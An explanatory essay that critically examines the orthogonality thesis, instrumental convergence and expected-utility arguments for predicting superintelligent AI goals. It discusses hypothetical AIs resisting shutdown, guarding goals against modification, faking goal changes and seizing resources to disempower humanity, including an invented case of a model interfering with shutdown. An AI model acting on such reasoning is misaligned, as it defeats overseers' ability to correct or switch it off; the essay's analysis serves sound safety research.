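# How confidently can we predict what a superintelligent AI would want?

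## What the theory predicts and what confidence in it means

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one, but people who fund safety research or draft laws on AI need some view of what it would want before it exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the first superintelligence might have no rival and might be able to block any attempt to change its top goal. If so, by the time anyone can observe its goals, it may be too late to correct them.

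The best-known attempt to predict what a superintelligent AI would want is the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, the mathematician Olle Häggström's name for the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence taken together. Both claims depend on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve a final goal. For someone who saves money only to travel, travel is a final goal and money is an instrumental one.

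### The two theses

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and deliberately left out moral insight. Under that definition, a system could be brilliant and devote itself entirely to counting the grains of sand on one island.

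Bostrom hedged the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take the phrase "more or less" to mean that Bostrom was describing the typical case and allowing exceptions. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as the sand-counter, though Bostrom suspected that the sand-counter would be easier to build.

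Orthogonality alone therefore gives almost no grounds for predicting anything. Bostrom saw three other ways to predict what a system will want. If its designers know how to give it the goal they intend, their intentions help predict its behavior. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If neither holds, an observer can still look for instrumental goals that would be useful whatever the system's final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals serve most final goals in most situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

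The idea came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included protecting themselves, acquiring resources and guarding their goals against modification. In the conference talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. Without careful design, he said, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro (2016) later summarized the case for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason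 to stay on.

Bostrom's list is similar:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals intact
- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone feels a drive to file tax returns, but people file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they care about. Similarly, when the theory's supporters predict that an AI would "want" to survive, they mean that it would try to survive because doing so would help it achieve its other goals.

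The standard illustration of both theses is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom had already described in 2003. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to give it another goal. Orthogonality allows such a powerful mind to have such a silly goal. Instrumental convergence explains why it seizes resources and resists a change of goal. It does this without any hostility to people, though they might get in its way and their bodies contain matter it could use.

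Capping an agent's goal does not obviously stop it from acquiring resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips and is an expected-utility maximiser, meaning it gives each outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. After making the 32, it still cannot be quite certain that all of them meet the specification. Another check raises the probability slightly, and more resources allow more checks, so the agent keeps acquiring resources. This argument holds only if the agent can acquire them without giving up anything it cares about, and only if it is a maximiser to begin with, which is a separate dispute.

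Even by Bostrom's account, the prediction is coarse. An observer might foresee that a superintelligence would seek resources without knowing how, since it could find plans no human would think of. Bostrom added that the presence of other superintelligences would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understood.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined the theory from four directions, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives, and found both theses open to criticism. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but sufficient to call for caution and epistemic humility about predictions drawn from the theory. Häggström also called it the only framework available for making such predictions, and repeated the point in the 2020 paper with Miller and Yampolskiy. That is a reason to study the theory closely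 but not much of a reason to believe it, since the only available framework can still be a poor one. The call for caution also leaves open whether a reader should be 90% or 10% convinced, which depends a good deal on the claim in question.

### From "could" to "would"

The name "instrumental convergence" covers claims of very different strength. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish two readings of Omohundro's argument. On the weaker reading, an AI of generic design could end up with the drives Omohundro describes, while on the stronger one it very likely would.

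Armstrong and colleagues thought the weaker claim nearly certain. A computer programmed purely to play chess well would play better if it improved itself, secured more hardware and prevented its own shutdown, so each of these steps is consistent with its original program. Only unusual or specially tailored goals would safely rule such behaviour out. The stronger claim needs further assumptions, some of which they found plausible but unproven. One is that realistic AIs would have these drives in a very strong form and would sacrifice anything else to their goals. They concluded that Omohundro's paper worked much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also thought it useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because a designer can ask how and why a particular AI would depart from it.

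Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cut more finely. Bostrom's formulation moves from what would help agents to what agents are likely to do, and joins the two with the word "implying". Thorstad, a philosopher, separated the halves and added a further claim:

- Goal Realization: certain things, power among them, would raise most agents' chances of achieving their final goals.
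- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is a claim about goals taken one at a time, whereas Goal Pursuit is about whole agents, which usually have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others to one. Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gap. Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law outweighs that. The amount of money or power involved also matters. Most people want a monthly salary, far fewer would take great power if it meant seriously harming others, and almost nobody sets out to rule the world.

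A defender of the theory can fairly reply that people refrain from robbing banks because of human values, and that by the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence need not have any of them. But this is again a claim about what is possible. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires showing that the AIs people actually build are likely to lack such restraints, or to hold them too weakly. Thorstad examined an informal argument for this and a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking, and concluded that neither establishes the claim. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could still be true even if both arguments fail.

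Anyone asked how much they believe "instrumental convergence" should answer separately for each of the three claims. They could consistently be 95% sure of Goal Realization, 60% sure of Goal Pursuit and 5% sure of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But because Catastrophic Goal Pursuit includes Goal Pursuit and adds to it, they could not coherently give it a higher probability than Goal Pursuit.

### Credences and how evidence moves them

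Percentages like these are credences, or degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Evidence should change them by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose that someone gives the theory a credence of 50% and gives the other 50% to a single rival. Testers tell an AI model that they are about to shut it down, and the model interferes with the shutdown. Under the theory, the probability of seeing this was 0.9. Under the rival, on which the model is merely reproducing a pattern from human stories about AI, it was 0.7. (All the figures are invented for the illustration.) The new credence in the theory is the share of the total probability that the theory contributes:

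(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

So an observation that fits the theory very well has raised the credence only from 50% to about 56%, because it fits the rival nearly as well. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. If the observation had had a probability of only 0.09 under the rival, the ratio would have been 10 and the credence would have risen to about 91%.

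If the model had accepted the shutdown, the relevant probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.3, and the credence would have dropped to 25%. With these numbers, a failed prediction lowers credence in the theory much more than a successful one raises it. It would take nine independent successes to raise the credence from 50% to above 90%. Nine tests of closely related models with similar prompts would raise it much less, because they would not be independent. The starting credence, or prior, matters too. After one success, a sceptic who began at 10% would move to 12.5% and a believer who began at 90% would move to 92%, so they would remain about as far apart as before.

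A likelihood ratio also depends on which two claims it compares. Armstrong and colleagues noted that critics had often proposed "easy" ways to remove the danger from advanced AI, and that defenders had found a flaw every time. They counted this as some evidence both that AIs could behave dangerously and that they probably would, but stressed that it proved neither. The evidence seems reasonably good for the "could" claim but weaker for the "would" claim. A defender only has to describe one way a proposed safeguard might fail, and such ways would probably exist even if most AIs turned out harmless. The critics' failures are therefore nearly as likely if the "would" claim is false as if it is true, so the ratio is not far above 1.

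### Why nobody can check the calibration

The arithmetic keeps a person's credences consistent with one another, but it cannot show that the inputs were sensible. To check that, forecasters use calibration, the match between stated credences and how often the claims turn out true. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) illustrates the ideal case, in which exactly 80% of the instances to which a model gives a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. A weather forecaster can run this test within a few months by counting how many of the days with an 80% forecast of rain were wet.

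Testing calibration requires many predictions, so *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines it for a set of them. A single prediction cannot be calibrated in any useful sense. If someone gives 70% credence to the claim that the first superintelligence will seek power, and it does, the outcome fits 70% but would have fitted 95% even better. If it does not, that still does not show that 70% was wrong.

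We do not yet have even that one outcome. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It has not arrived, so no forecast has resolved and nobody can score the forecasters. Predictions about goals are even harder to check. People could at least hope to recognise the arrival of human-level AI, but they cannot see an AI's final goals, and Thorstad points out that a system trying to disempower humanity would be unlikely to serve its goals by announcing the plan. Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit are also claims about a wide range of agents, so the conduct of one superintelligence would not settle them.

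People who have forecast other things well may not be reliable forecasters of what a superintelligence would want. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long and vague ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an accomplished election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They argue that the forecaster's record should not persuade anyone, because elections are too unlike alien landings for the skill to carry over. This objection has force but is not decisive, because it is also a matter of judgement how different a superintelligence would be from elections or chatbots.

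Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerated small probabilities are very hard to detect from a track record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates the probability of every rarer event, sometimes enormously. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to score probability forecasts, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. A modest number of resolved questions would be enough to distinguish a habit of saying 50% from a habit of saying 90%. But if one person puts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of ten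 thousand, and if the higher figure is an exaggeration, no track record that person could realistically build would reveal it.

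## Conceptual arguments about which goals are possible

Since nobody can observe a superintelligence, the easiest way to study its goals is to reason about which goals it could have, which requires no data. This reasoning may reveal a contradiction in some combination of intelligence and goal, or it may reveal none. The method suits the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about which combinations are possible.

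A critic can easily show that there are some goals a superintelligence could not have. It would be far more reassuring to show that it could not have any of the goals that would be disastrous for people. Three of the four challenges that Häggström examined in 2019 are relevant here: goals that refer to the agent itself, a challenge from physics, and moral realism.

### Why almost any goal seems possible

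Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis by starting with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. If someone can measure a goal's achievement, they can turn the goal into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagined asking a similar ideal agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible.

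Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal, even a designer with unlimited resources would fail, and so would a human society after a million years of well-funded effort. The society would not have to share the goal. Armstrong suggested that a powerful being might have threatened to destroy the society unless it produced the design.

Critics who think that real intelligence includes reconsidering one's goals will not count AIXI as an example, because it cannot reconsider its reward signal. The million-year society is harder to dismiss. Armstrong also pointed out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, so critics have to explain why a much cleverer bomb would. Still, he claimed only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that people could actually build, not to have proved it.

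Armstrong also conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. One is the wish to be stupid, which Bostrom had already treated as an exception. Armstrong added that it is hard to see how an agent with such a wish would have become intelligent. Another example uses Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system of a certain strength has a true statement it cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement for the more intelligent being it could become. Growing more intelligent would not help, because the statement it wanted to prove would change as well.

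Armstrong excluded these goals, along with goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to consult. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also excludes goals that no agent could pursue well, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong was more willing to allow impossible goals. He thought an AI could want to disprove a basic law of logic, just as mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic is inconsistent.

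These exceptions refute the claim that any goal whatever is possible, but they do not rule out harmful goals. Goals such as making paperclips, winning at chess and seizing territory do not refer to the agent's intelligence, and all are simple enough to pursue.

### Goals that a better physics might dissolve

The theory predicts that an AI will want both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goals. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argued that these can conflict, because a better model might show that the old goal makes no sense. He imagined an AI whose designers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that souls do not exist. A goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life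 might also turn out to make no sense.

Tegmark left open what the AI would do next. It might stop, or it might adopt the nearest thing to a soul that its new physics allows, and an observer could not work out from the original wording which substitute it would choose. The challenge therefore weakens one of Bostrom's routes to prediction, which relies on designers' intentions, because designers could know exactly what they had asked for and still not know what the AI would end up pursuing.

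Goals that refer only to physical quantities would remain well defined. Tegmark's examples include entropy, the computing capacity of the universe and the share of all matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans. He knew of no such goal that would guarantee humanity's survival. Humans do not appear to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably pursue it better without them. This argument is slightly overstated, because an AI that maximised the share of matter in human form would keep humans around, though probably not in conditions anyone would choose.

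If Tegmark is right, there are some goals a superintelligence could not keep. But the goals most at risk are ones that people would like it to have, such as happiness and meaning. The goal of making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size should remain fairly well defined even after a revolution in physics.

### How an agent preserves its goals, and when it would not

Tegmark's challenge casts doubt on goal preservation, the prediction that an AI will try to keep its final goal. Häggström (2021) illustrates the argument for goal preservation in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* with a paperclip maximiser that starts to wonder whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and because it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. In most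 situations, keeping its goal would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps it. As Bostrom noted, this applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever machine with the goal of maximising paperclips could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". In their preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström applied the same reasoning to wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own internal measure of success. They concluded that such an AI had really wanted a high reading on that measure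 all along.

Häggström later admitted that the reply to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The reply also somewhat weakens the theory's predictive power. If any change of final goal shows that the old goal was never final, goal preservation is true by definition. Someone who has watched an AI make paperclips for ten years cannot tell whether paperclips are its final goal or a goal it would abandon after learning more.

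In some cases, even an agent with a perfectly stable outlook would rewrite its final goal. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI that can read its source code and wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt that goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

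One might ask why it doesn't just act like an ecosystem-lover while still wanting paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, answered with a villain who holds a gun and a scanner that reads goals. When somebody can see the goal itself, changing it is part of the best course of action and pretending will not do. They gave three conditions that probably cover most such cases:

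- The agent expects the change to bring a better result by the standard of its old goal.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goal.

An AI can have reason to change its goals even when nobody threatens it. In the preprint, an AI promises a woman called Alice a reward for a favour. Alice refuses because she can see that the AI would have nothing to gain by rewarding her afterwards. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can trust it, and the AI does better even by its original goals. A reputation for honesty would sometimes work too. Bostrom had listed this kind of case among his own exceptions. He added that an agent might have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or might delete part of a goal that took up too much memory.

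Even the captor case depends on a disputed point about rationality. Häggström noted that the paperclip maximiser gives in under the two classical decision theories, causal and evidential. It apparently would not give in under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach that its developers designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

How much this matters depends on how many rivals of similar power an AI has. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal. One that faces a few powerful agents would probably modify its goal somewhat. Thousands of equally powerful AIs in fierce competition might give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on one that helps them survive. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any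 level of intelligence and any goal can go together in any given environment. The weak version holds only that more or less any such pair can go together in some environment. Their examples refute the strong version but not the weak one.

These arguments offer little reassurance, as Miller and colleagues themselves stressed. A single superintelligence without rivals is the most likely to keep its goals, and would also do the most damage if those goals were bad. Humans might benefit from an AI changing its goals while they can still switch it off, but only if they can read its goals well enough to make faking a change risky.

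### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

A different line of attack accepts the orthogonality thesis and denies that it can support any conclusion about danger. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard argument for catastrophe from two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

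Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but exceeds it. The premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If so, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument.

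They argued that no single meaning of "intelligence" fits both claims. A chess program plays superbly but threatens nobody, because it has no knowledge of anything beyond the game. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and its opponent's state of mind, affect its chances of winning. But if it could do that, they argued, it could presumably also consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile. People often do this, for example when an adult lets a child win.

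Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Defenders of the theory readily suppose that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose it would never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found no principled way to separate the thoughts it would have from those it would not.

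Häggström replied that calling a claim "accessible" to an agent can mean either that the agent can consider it or that the agent would conclude it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing all humans is bad, since people can, but it might not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For an AI that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Such an AI would reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, provided that the number of wins stays the same, because it reasons well enough to see that the claim is false by that measure.

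If the claim means something that does not depend on the AI's goal, such as that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, the AI can agree and still kill everyone, because it does not care about the Ten Commandments. Dung makes a similar distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers. Orthogonality requires only that it might not want to act on its conclusions.

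This seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, because neither premise becomes obviously false if we use a single, broad meaning of intelligence that includes understanding ethics. Human experience suggests that more intelligent creatures reflect more on their goals, but Häggström thought it unclear how often a superintelligence would do so. The prediction that it would rarely change its goal after reflecting depends entirely on the argument for goal preservation.

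The goal-preservation argument also applies only to an agent that already has a settled goal. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton about how minds develop before that point. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation might depend on each other. If so, systems that became superintelligent would tend to acquire moral abilities, though there could be exceptions. Dung fairly replies that having moral abilities does not imply having moral motives. But the goal-preservation argument does not rule out Railton's suggestion, because it does not show which goal an agent will acquire first. Dung accepts that one could undermine orthogonality by showing that an agent needs particular goals to learn certain skills, and leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could develop under any training reward.

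If Müller and Cannon are right, a superintelligence can reflect on its goals and change them. That does not show which goals it would end up with, or that it would be harmless. They themselves mention that it might conclude that human extinction is ethically best.

### Would moral truth move a superintelligence?

Häggström's reply fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. This requires three claims, which Häggström jointly calls the Moral Realism Tall Order:

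- Moral realism: objective moral truths exist.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense Häggström gives it: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Moral internalism: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Moral realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more inclined than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a superintelligence might not be.

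Dung's main objection is that internalism, even if true without exceptions, would not rule out a superintelligence that acts immorally. An amoralist understands moral theory perfectly and gives others good advice, but feels no pull to follow it. Strict internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that the person is not sincerely judging that they ought to act, because a real moral judgement must motivate. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalism would imply only that it was insincere or lacked the concept of wrongness.

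The objection works against internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement. It is weaker against the causal claim that grasping moral truth changes what a mind wants. But that claim needs evidence about minds and can't be established by definition. Bostrom's defence also applies to it, since an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully.

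If all three claims were true, a paperclip maximiser would presumably give up paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis would fail badly. Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral AI would then have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

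Some positions fall between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of asking where an AI's changing goals could eventually settle. The orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal as an endpoint, while the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only one. There might instead be a few dozen, some good for people and some terrible, and designers would have to make sure that an AI started out near a good one.

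### Petersen's argument from learning

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried to show that a superintelligence would be friendly without assuming moral realism, mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts. Petersen argues that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. So an AI with a complicated goal has to learn what its goal is.

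Petersen argues that an AI could learn its final goals by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs and half-specified goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. An apparent objection is that learning requires a standard of success, and whatever standard the AI used would be its real final goal. Petersen answers that coherence guides the process but is too formal to be a goal itself.

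Petersen then argued that coherence extends over time, so a coherent agent would treat its future selves as partners in a shared project. Petersen contrasted this with Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self. The partnership would also include descendants, because software that can copy and split itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.

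The last steps of the argument are Petersen's own. If an AI expects its successors to carry on its project, it should see itself as carrying on the project of its predecessors, including its human designers. It can work out that they wanted useful paperclips, which requires people with paper to clip. The designers were in turn carrying on other people's projects. An AI still working out its goal would therefore try to make that goal cohere with everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

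The steps in Petersen's argument that link the AI back to its designers look weakest. Bostrom suggested that a line of software agents might count as one continuing agent if they share the same final values. Designers whose values differ from the AI's would not belong to such a line. Petersen can answer that the AI's values are not settled yet, so it is not yet true or false that they differ. But then something other than coherence must lead the AI to give weight to its designers' wishes, because an agent's goals can be thoroughly coherent and still ignore or oppose those wishes. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, who consistently tries to maximise suffering.

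Petersen also conceded that the argument does not apply to simple goals. If someone could specify one kind of paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions, and that goal were enough to get a superintelligence going, "we would still be in serious trouble". So even if every step is correct, the argument covers only AIs that must learn their goals.

Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, noting that his whole argument is much less plausible than its individual steps. Six independent steps with a probability of 80% each, for example, would have a joint probability of 26%. His estimate is useful mainly because he set out to make the best case against Bostrom and still left about a 70% chance that superintelligences will not automatically be ethical.

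### From possible to probable

None of these arguments shows that harmful goals are impossible for a superintelligence, and only moral realism and Petersen's argument come close to trying. It is reasonable to be confident in a restricted thesis along Armstrong's lines. But people often draw much more from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that go under the same name:

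- A superintelligence with almost any goal is possible.
- There is a substantial chance that a superintelligence would be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so an unfriendly superintelligence is nearly certain.

In the essay's poll of readers about what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose an option on which there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was reworded, 10 of 13 chose options about only what is possible. The samples are tiny and the answers depended on the wording, but the results suggest that the thesis's name is confusing. In statistics, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

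Arguments that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival usually treat its goals as a random pick from a vast number of possible ones, hardly any of which are compatible with human survival. But developers do not pick goals at random. Nearly all of them want an AI that people can live with, and the essay points out that this could produce a strong link between intelligence and friendly goals in practice, whatever is possible in theory. Skills and motives might also be linked for technical reasons, for example if an AI could not model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom's suspicion that a sand-counter would be easier to build also implies that some goals are more likely than others.

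Armstrong thought the orthogonality thesis mattered to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Even a harmful final goal may not be enough for catastrophe. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants that an AI could have any goal but denies that having a goal gives it a reason to seize extreme amounts of resources.

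Someone who accepts Petersen's 30% probability that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical can assign at most 70% to a superintelligence with harmful goals. The right figure might be 5% if developers usually manage to give AIs the goals they intend, or 60% if they usually fail. The arguments for orthogonality would be equally sound in both cases, so they are not evidence for one figure over the other.

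## Whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility

The arguments about possible goals don't establish how an AI would pursue its goal. Many predictions assume that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. Bostrom's argument about the agent that wants just 32 paperclips depends on this assumption. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also relies on it and calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

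People often defend the assumption with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem is sound, but deriving a prediction about AI from it takes several further steps.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. There are four conditions, or axioms:

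- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when it would get C the rest of the time in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage between 0 and 100.
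- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is good enough that it prefers the gamble to B, and another is bad enough that it prefers B.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to nothing. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed dinner and a 40% chance of the holiday, the dinner has a utility of 0.4. The agent will then prefer the dinner to a 30% chance of the holiday, and will be indifferent between a 50% chance of the dinner and a 20% chance of the holiday.

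The numbers only describe the preferences, so the agent does not have to calculate anything. The axioms do not limit which outcomes the agent values, and they do not involve money, losses or other agents.

### From losing money to maximising

A different kind of argument, the money pump, provides the link to real agents. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 coin for the swap. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C in return for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, 3 coins poorer. The trader can then repeat the cycle.

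In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the agent know in advance what decision problem it faces. The agent therefore pays for something it knew it could keep for free. If a trader had surprised it, the loss might show only that it was badly informed.

The inference about advanced AI then runs as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a sure loss.
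2. Training, competition and the agent's own efforts to improve will remove behaviour that leads to sure losses.
3. A sufficiently advanced agent will therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. By the theorem, it will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws the more careful conclusion that people should not expect to predict where an advanced agent will violate the axioms. Strong enough optimisation should already have removed any violation obvious enough for people to predict. The agent could still violate the axioms in ways too subtle for people to find.

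### Incomplete preferences

Some violations of the expected-utility axioms probably don't expose an agent to a sure loss. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive the expected-utility theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities, and many others have written as if some theorem showed that non-maximisers are exploitable. Armstrong and colleagues described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem this way even while criticising Omohundro. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite and found none that shows non-maximisers are exploitable. Money-pump arguments come closer to showing this, but they rest on assumptions that might be false.

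The weak point is the assumption that a capable agent's preferences are complete. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A gap in preferences can lead to a loss. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, who wanted every swap, this person didn't prefer to make either one. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album rather than swap it for the egg alone.

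Thornley shows that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The rule could force such a choice only if every option at a later stage were worse than something the agent had passed up, and an agent that foresaw this would not have gone on to that stage. The result also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

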